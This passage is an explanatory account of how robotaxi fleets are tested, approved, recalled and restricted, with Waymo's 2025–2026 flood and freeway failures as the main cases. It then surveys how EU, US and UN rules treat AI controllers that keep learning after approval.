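A company usually starts in simulation and on closed courses, then moves to public roads with a **safety driver** who can take over. Next it removes the safety driver, carries employees and then paying passengers, and extends the service to more streets and conditions. In a new city, Waymo first has people drive the cars manually, as Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) explain in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*.

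Nuro, which makes the driving software for Lucid cars that will carry Uber passengers, began testing the cars with no one in the driver's seat in November 2026. By October 2025 it held a state permit to operate in two Bay Area counties and had applied to carry passengers with a safety driver, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Uber to launch Bay Area robotaxi service next year* (2025). In May 2026 it received a permit for driverless tests. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that the tests began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and that employee rides will follow.

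Before removing the drivers, Nuro combined road tests, large-scale simulation and closed-course trials in Las Vegas. In those trials, empty cars had to handle crossing pedestrians and road users who failed to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). The public launch has slipped from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Nuro's chief operating officer said the company needed to refine the product and obtain its last permits.

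Motional, a company backed by Hyundai, began carrying Uber customers in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a safety driver behind the wheel, and announced on 2 December that it was removing the safety drivers, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Months of supervised rides could reveal problems with pick-ups and passengers while someone could still take over. Motional limits the service to downtown, fixed pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment areas.

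In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless car may operate, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have permits to test without one.

Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, software and operations are safe. For heavy vehicles, the minimum is 500,000 miles per phase (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

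The mileage requirement provides little evidence of safety by itself. By the zero-failure calculation used earlier, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the crash rate is below about one in 17,000 miles. In Waymo's early tests in Phoenix, described below, actual or simulated contacts occurred about once every 130,000 miles. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

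Regulators also widen permission in steps. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's paid driverless service in August 2023 for San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It added part of the Los Angeles area in 2024, San José in 2025, and further areas of Northern and Southern California in August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency protested the 2026 expansion, partly because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The CPUC's staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road and had already approved the area nearly nine months earlier.

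### How Waymo approves new software

Waymo approves a configuration of its driving system for a specific use, vehicle and operating domain. Webb and colleagues describe a review that draws on hazard analysis, a large set of test scenarios and **simulated deployments**, which estimate how the system would perform without a driver. The company measures whether the cars avoid crashes, complete their trips and obey the rules of the road. A board of executives from safety, engineering and product teams resolves the harder safety questions.

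One kind of simulated deployment runs new software on old driving logs. In the other, the software drives on public roads with a safety driver, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The second kind avoids much of the weakness of shadow mode because the software controls the car for most of the drive.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that, after each takeover, continues the car's path as the software would have driven it. If that path overlaps with another road user's recorded path, a model of human reactions estimates whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact.

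A study of self-driving cars in the Phoenix area covered 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without them. The researchers counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, and expected none of them to cause severe injuries. This result depends on their model of human reactions and on the driving conditions. The roads had speed limits of at most 45 mph, and driverless cars did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms. The study therefore provided no evidence about driverless cars on flooded streets or freeways.

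In 2025, Waymo staff published *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, guidelines for approving software releases. Under these guidelines, the company assesses the remaining risk in each new release candidate before deploying it, so approval of one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

Waymo's defect reports, which are in a public database of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), are consistent with this account. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a fault involving school buses to software from its driverless release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. It could hardly have dated the fault this way if each car had been changing its own policy between releases. This is good evidence that Waymo's driving models change through batch updates, but it does not establish the same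 for other companies.

Waymo can also change how its fleet behaves without a new driving model. Within hours, it can close roads on the cars' maps or withdraw the cars in certain weather. Such changes usually make the service more cautious, but they also alter the system that the company tested.

### When stopped cars block the road

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it should proceed. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that replies came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service in the city.

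The cars had detected the dark signals, and a single car can reasonably request confirmation, but too many cars requested it at once. Suppose 40 remote assistants can each answer one request a minute. If 800 cars send requests within ten minutes, 400 are still waiting at the end. A trial with 50 cars would not reveal this problem, however many months it ran.

When a driverless car stops in traffic, it shifts some of the risk to other people. Webb and colleagues describe a system that compares the risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. Schwall and colleagues counted 18 actual contacts, of which 14 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Waymo. The Waymo was stationary in eight of those 14. This does not show that Waymo's cars stopped too readily, because rear-end collisions made up 34% of contacts when simulated ones were included, the same as their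 share of all US collisions.

A stopped driverless car can delay an ambulance or trap traffic behind it. California's 2026 rules therefore require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

### Driving into floodwater, stopping in it and staying away

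By 2026, Waymo was operating in cities with much heavier rain than Phoenix. On 4 April, crews pulled an empty car from high water in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, floodwater swept another empty car into a creek there, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the second car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. The main failure was in what the car decided to do after detecting the water. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle, but it does not help if the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

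Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a **recall**, the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect. A company that owns its fleet can carry out a recall by changing software or operating limits remotely.

Waymo decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles. Sources differ on when it filed the recall. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) gives 30 April, an acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026) dates the company's report 1 May, and the published report has a submission date of 6 May.

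Waymo first narrowed the cars' operating domain while it worked on a permanent remedy. This limit protects the cars only if the company can predict where and when roads will flood. In May, after Waymo had introduced the limit, another of its cars drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company paused service there. Public accounts do not establish whether the car failed to detect the water or misjudged it.

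By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem in San Antonio, and it opened the service there to all users of its app, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars there had the opposite problem. They stopped in or near the water, one of them in a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around them. Waymo paused the service that day, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

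The cars had apparently detected the water, since they stopped instead of driving on. Stopping was probably safer for the cars and their passengers than entering deep water, but it obstructed the street. It is unclear whether the changes made after the Texas floods caused this behaviour. Cars had also stalled on a flooded street in Austin in the spring.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms arrived. The company had discussed the forecast with San Francisco's mayor and said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. An early pause prevents both kinds of failure, but passengers lose the service and the cars gain no experience in the conditions they need to learn to handle.

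### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that, before the launch, one of the company's engineering directors said crashes are more severe at freeway speeds and construction and police activity can differ there. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* describes how the company gave access to a small share of riders first and then to more. Failures caused by construction and police activity later ended the freeway service.

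In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. These faults require different corrections, because better recognition does not help a car that detects the cones but still rates the closed lane as safer.

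The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo installed it between 16 and 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return to freeway driving in July, but Waymo told NHTSA that it began on 25 June.

On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were driving slowly to hold back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November, so some reports date it a week late.

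The Burlingame closure came more than four months after the return to freeways, so even a long period of operation had not shown that the correction worked. The three cars also don't count as three independent failures. A human driver who misreads a line of cones usually does so alone, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, as they had in April and May.

Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only in California. It continued freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The fleet therefore returned to the safety-driver stage on freeways, while driverless rides continued on city streets.

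A few days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving there, and the other for cars that did not stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes a press count of 3,871 vehicles, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488. The summer recall also listed 3,871, so a reporter may have carried that figure over.

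### What a crash record can miss

Waymo claims its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the spring of 2026, its published data covered 170 million driverless miles, far more than the 65,000 miles of 2020. The data support a claim about ordinary driving, but the comparison comes from Waymo and depends on matching its cars with human drivers on similar roads.

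Raw crash counts can also make a service look more dangerous than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 crashes of autonomous vehicles recorded in California in 2026 by 19 November. That figure is not adjusted for mileage, and Waymo had by far the largest service. Involvement in a crash also does not establish fault. In January, for example, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation.

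In response to the freeway ban, Waymo said that the Route 101 incidents had involved no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents". The lack of collisions is compatible with the DMV's decision. Thirteen cars entered closed freeway lanes in April and May, and crash counts don't include cars that drive past a road crew without hitting anyone. The claim that the incidents were largely isolated is harder to accept, because the same kind of failure returned after a recall meant to correct it.

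An average over all roads can also hide danger on some of them. If freeway construction zones make up a tiny part of the mileage, the cars could drive much worse than people do there and still have an excellent overall record. To judge the freeway service, the DMV needs to know how many closures the cars passed and how often they entered one.

### Cruise loses its permits and Tesla expands in Texas

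Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate without drivers in 2023. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The system had not recognised what had happened, so it attempted a manoeuvre designed to clear the road and added to her injuries.

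On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV acted more narrowly against Waymo, barring it from freeways but letting it continue on city streets. The 2026 rules explicitly allow such targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. A narrow limit is useful only if the regulator can trust the company's account of where the danger lies, and the DMV had concluded that it could not trust Cruise's.

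Tesla moved faster in Texas, which has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and does not require California's sequence of permits. It started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began running some cars without an employee in January 2026. Texas Public Radio reports that Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in the state in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November. Tesla's San Antonio service began on 9 November, covering 274 square miles.

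If every registered car drove the same distance each month, the larger fleet would cover as many miles in one month as the smaller one would in three years. As in the earlier fleet-expansion example, a record from 42 cars can justify only a small part of that growth. Registration figures also do not show how many cars carried passengers without a supervisor.

Tesla claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, though Texas Public Radio notes reports of several collisions. The claim is useful evidence only if we know how many miles the taxis have driven unsupervised. Waymo's detailed defect reports make its failures more visible, so a longer list of known faults does not prove that its cars are less safe than Tesla's.

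### What sends a fleet back a stage

The table compares Waymo's main setbacks by whether the cars detected the condition.

| Event | Did the cars detect it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September 2025 | Yes, but a car slowed and then left too early | New software and a recall |
| Power cut, December 2025 | Yes, but replies from remote staff came late | City service paused |
| San Antonio flood, 20 April 2026 | Yes, but the car drove on slowly | Narrower operating limits and a recall |
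| Phoenix freeway closures, April 2026 | No, they missed the signs | Freeway driving restricted |
| Bay Area freeway closures, May 2026 | Missed, given too little priority, or both | Freeway driving restricted, then a recall |
| San Francisco floods, 18 November 2026 | Apparently, but they blocked the road | City service paused |
| Burlingame closure, 5 November 2026 | Not publicly established | State freeway ban and a recall |

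None of these conditions was clearly outside the approved operating domain at the time. Waymo usually redrew the boundary after a failure had shown where it should have been. The cars often detected the condition and then responded badly, so better sensors alone would not have prevented most of the events. Tests therefore have to cover the whole response, including how a stopped car affects surrounding traffic.

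Fleets could be returned to more limited service without a crash. Waymo cut back its own service when a single event revealed a serious hazard, as in San Antonio, or when several cars made the same mistake, as on the freeways. The DMV cited the return of the problem after corrective action and, with Cruise, also the loss of reliable information. Narrow restrictions came quickly, within hours in San Antonio, but permanent fixes took weeks or months.

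Before Waymo's cars can return to freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It has not publicly set a pass mark. By the zero-failure calculation, the cars would have to encounter about 300 closures, in varied layouts, lighting and traffic, without entering any of them to show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1 in 100.

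## Do regulators allow a controller to keep learning after approval?

A regulator usually approves the version of a controller that its developer tested. If the controller keeps learning in operation, each update creates a new version that nobody has tested. As of late 2026, European AI law and US medical-device law most clearly permit continued learning, but only for changes that the developer described before approval.

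### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a **conformity assessment**, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Some providers do this themselves, and others need an outside body to do it.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act (European Commission, online edition) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

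Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning in use does not need reassessment for changes that the provider fixed in advance and recorded in the technical documentation. Under Recital 128, the original assessment must also have covered those changes, so a general warning that the policy will change is not enough. CERRE, a think tank whose series on the Act was supported by Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others, concludes that online learning can avoid reassessment if it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

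The rules on routine retraining are unclear. CERRE gives the example of a company that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may change the tool's accuracy for some groups. The same uncertainty applies to a policy retrained on the latest year of plant data. The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines, but for now much depends on how broad the provider's first assessment was. A broad assessment allows for later changes but requires more evidence at the start.

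A customer, such as a building owner, who substantially modifies a high-risk controller becomes its provider under the Act and takes over the original provider's duties.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Any policy that learns in a closed loop has one, since its actions determine which data it collects. The meaning of "biased" is less clear for a machine. In an earlier example, a cooling policy stopped proposing 46 °F water because it had learned only from its own recent choices. An engineer would call that a harmful feedback loop, but a lawyer could argue that the provision is about unfair treatment of people. The provision sets no numerical limit under either reading.

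### When the duties start and which controllers they reach

Neither article applies to high-risk controllers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. It did not change the rules on learning.

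It also clarified a grace period that gives providers a reason to leave a design unchanged. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data counts as a significant change, so a cautious provider might postpone a useful update rather than risk losing the exemption. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

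Many of the controllers described so far fall partly or wholly outside these rules. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply to them only when the EU writes equivalents into those laws. The 2026 amendment put machinery, including many industrial robots, in the same group. By August 2028, machinery law must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including Article 15. Article 43 is not on the list of provisions to carry over, but machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE notes will apply from January 2027.

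A cooling policy may not be classed as high-risk. Under the amended Article 6, a system used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An office building's energy-saving policy would probably qualify for this exception, but a policy that cools an operating theatre might not.

### Change plans for US medical devices

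The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed scheme for approving updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a **predetermined change control plan** with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, added in 2022, provides the legal basis. The FDA's current guidance on writing a plan, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding.

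The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous edition, sets out what a plan should contain:

- a description of each planned change and the performance expected afterwards
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

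The 2024 guidance explicitly covers both automatic updates, which it calls continuous learning, and updates that people review. StarFish Medical, a device maker, says the 2025 edition has the same scope. Healthcare Dive reports that plans should also make clear whether every device receives the same update or whether devices adapt to a particular clinic or patient. Local adaptation can turn one approved product into hundreds of different policies, and good results at one hospital would be weak evidence about the version at another.

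Manufacturers have to follow the plan closely. Releasing an update that missed its pass mark would deviate from it, and a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The FDA can respond to violations with measures that include seizing the devices. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) therefore advises companies to specify and validate changes beforehand, then implement them "exactly as planned".

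The law also limits drift between generations of products. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. The updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA reviews it in a new application.

Europe has no equally clear route for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how device law and the AI Act apply together to a device that keeps learning.

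### Aviation guidance assumes a fixed model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) left online learning out of the scope of its second concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist or work with people, and it assumes that developers train the model and freeze it before approval. It is guidance, not law. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

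The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes, in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, and "learning" AI, which continues to change, because the two need different kinds of assurance. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not create a way to approve a controller that learns in flight.

These documents do not ban online learning, but ordinary certification law makes it difficult. In both Europe and the United States, changes to a certified aircraft's design need approval, although minor changes can follow a simpler procedure. A flight controller that changed its own parameters would have to comply with these rules, and neither the European nor the US authority has explained how it could. NASA's E1, described earlier, could learn in flight because it was a research aircraft on a test range.

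### United Nations rules for automated driving

The United Nations develops vehicle rules that countries can adopt as part of **type approval**, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. These rules bind manufacturers only where a country or the EU applies them. The United States instead lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and states such as California grant permission to run driverless cars.

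UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, requires a vehicle manufacturer to have an audited system for managing software updates, keep a record of the software in each vehicle type, and assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing the update.

In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to a vote in June. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Under UN procedure, a new regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after countries are notified, so the rule is not yet binding in late 2026.

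*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157, which covers automated cars whose driver must be able to take over, and an EU regulation for fully automated vehicles. Both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent, careful human driver. A careful driver adapts to new road layouts and signs, so a frozen policy could meet this standard at approval and fall below it years later.

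Together these rules favour updates that the manufacturer prepares, tests and records centrally. A car that retrained itself on the road would be hard to reconcile with Regulation 156, because its software would soon differ from the manufacturer's record. In-service monitoring works with either approach, because a manufacturer can collect driving data without letting the cars learn from it directly.

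| Rules | Binding in late 2026? | What they cover | Position on learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk AI, with cars, aircraft and machinery under their own laws | Permits changes fixed and assessed in advance |
| FDA change plans | The law is binding, the guidance is not | Medical devices | Permits automatic or manual updates within an authorised plan |
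| EASA concept paper | No | Machine learning that assists or works with people in aviation | Out of scope, since it assumes a frozen model |
| FAA roadmap | No | Safety assurance for AI in aviation | Left open |
| UN Regulation 156 | Yes, where countries apply it | Vehicle software updates | Permits controlled updates, with no clear route for cars that retrain themselves |
| UN draft on automated driving | Not yet | Automated driving systems | Relies on a safety case and monitoring, with no clear route for cars that retrain themselves |

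### Retraining a cooling policy every month or every hour

Suppose a policy controls a hospital's cooling and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to it. The provider wants to keep improving the policy as the chillers age.

Under a monthly plan, the provider declares that the sensors, reward and network design will stay the same and that the chilled-water setpoint will remain between 42 °F and 46 °F. No new version may choose a setpoint more than 1 °F from that of the originally approved version on a fixed set of recorded conditions. Each month, engineers retrain the policy, replay sixty days of records, and run the candidate in shadow mode for two weeks. If the candidate fails any check, the previous version stays in control.

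This plan produces at most 12 versions a year, and the engineers test every one. It has a good chance of avoiding a new assessment if the first one covered the limits and the tests. The special exemption for learning systems may not apply, because Recital 128 describes learning as *automatic* adaptation, which may not include retraining that engineers start and approve. But the provider may not need that exemption, because a change planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification.

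Updating the controller every hour produces 8,760 versions a year, each making only 12 decisions before it is replaced. That leaves no time to run each version in shadow mode for two weeks, and even replay is difficult. At the speed Ali and colleagues achieved in their hotel study, a single test process could replay only one recorded day before the next version was due. More computers would speed up replay, but not tests that must run at the pace of the real plant.

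The declared limits must also be measured from the approved version, as in the monthly plan. If each update could move the setpoint by up to 0.01 °F from the previous version, 24 updates a day for 30 days could move it by 7.2 °F. The FDA applies the same reasoning in its rule for comparing new devices with old ones.

Article 43(4) sets no minimum time between updates, so it does not rule out the hourly plan. The provider would have to get the learning procedure approved, including the automatic checks that reject a bad version, with evidence from the tests for learning procedures described earlier. Limits on the setpoint would not be enough, because they do not guarantee stability. An assessor could reasonably accept the monthly plan based on tests of each version, but would need much stronger evidence for the hourly one. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, which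 falls between the two plans.

### Strict version control and the risk of standing still

Under strict version control, the provider labels every version, tests it before release and records where and when it ran. This makes faults easier to trace, as in Waymo's school-bus case. If the policy changed every hour, investigators would need to recover the exact parameters, and perhaps the training data, from the hour of an accident.

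Version control also protects systems that depend on the controller. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An approved update improves the first program but changes what a "high-risk" score means, so the second program may perform worse even though it has not changed. A cooling policy could cause a similar problem if it started supplying warmer water to room controllers that engineers had tuned for colder water. Each component might pass its own assessment even if the combined system became less safe.

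The argument against freezing a policy is that conditions can change after approval and move outside what its tests covered. Requiring a full assessment for every update could make this worse by delaying a correction that everyone agrees is needed. CERRE notes that, under European product guidance, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For a neural network, though, it can be difficult to show which aspects those are.

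Strict version control still allows a policy to change, because batch updating, described earlier, lets developers correct it while keeping a record of every version. The remaining disagreement is about changes that happen faster than people can test an update. Fouling develops over months, so monthly retraining should usually keep up with it. A pump can fail in seconds, but a backup controller designed for that failure is easier to approve than a policy that has to learn to handle it as it happens.

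Sudden damage to an aircraft is a harder case. It may alter the controls in a way no backup was designed to handle, and the pilot may have only seconds to recover. E1's rapid model updates address this problem, but if an authority insisted on testing each new model first, it would rule out the method where it might help most. To approve the method, the authority would need evidence about the learning procedure across many kinds of damage, including cases where the sensors are also wrong. Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet set out what evidence would be enough.
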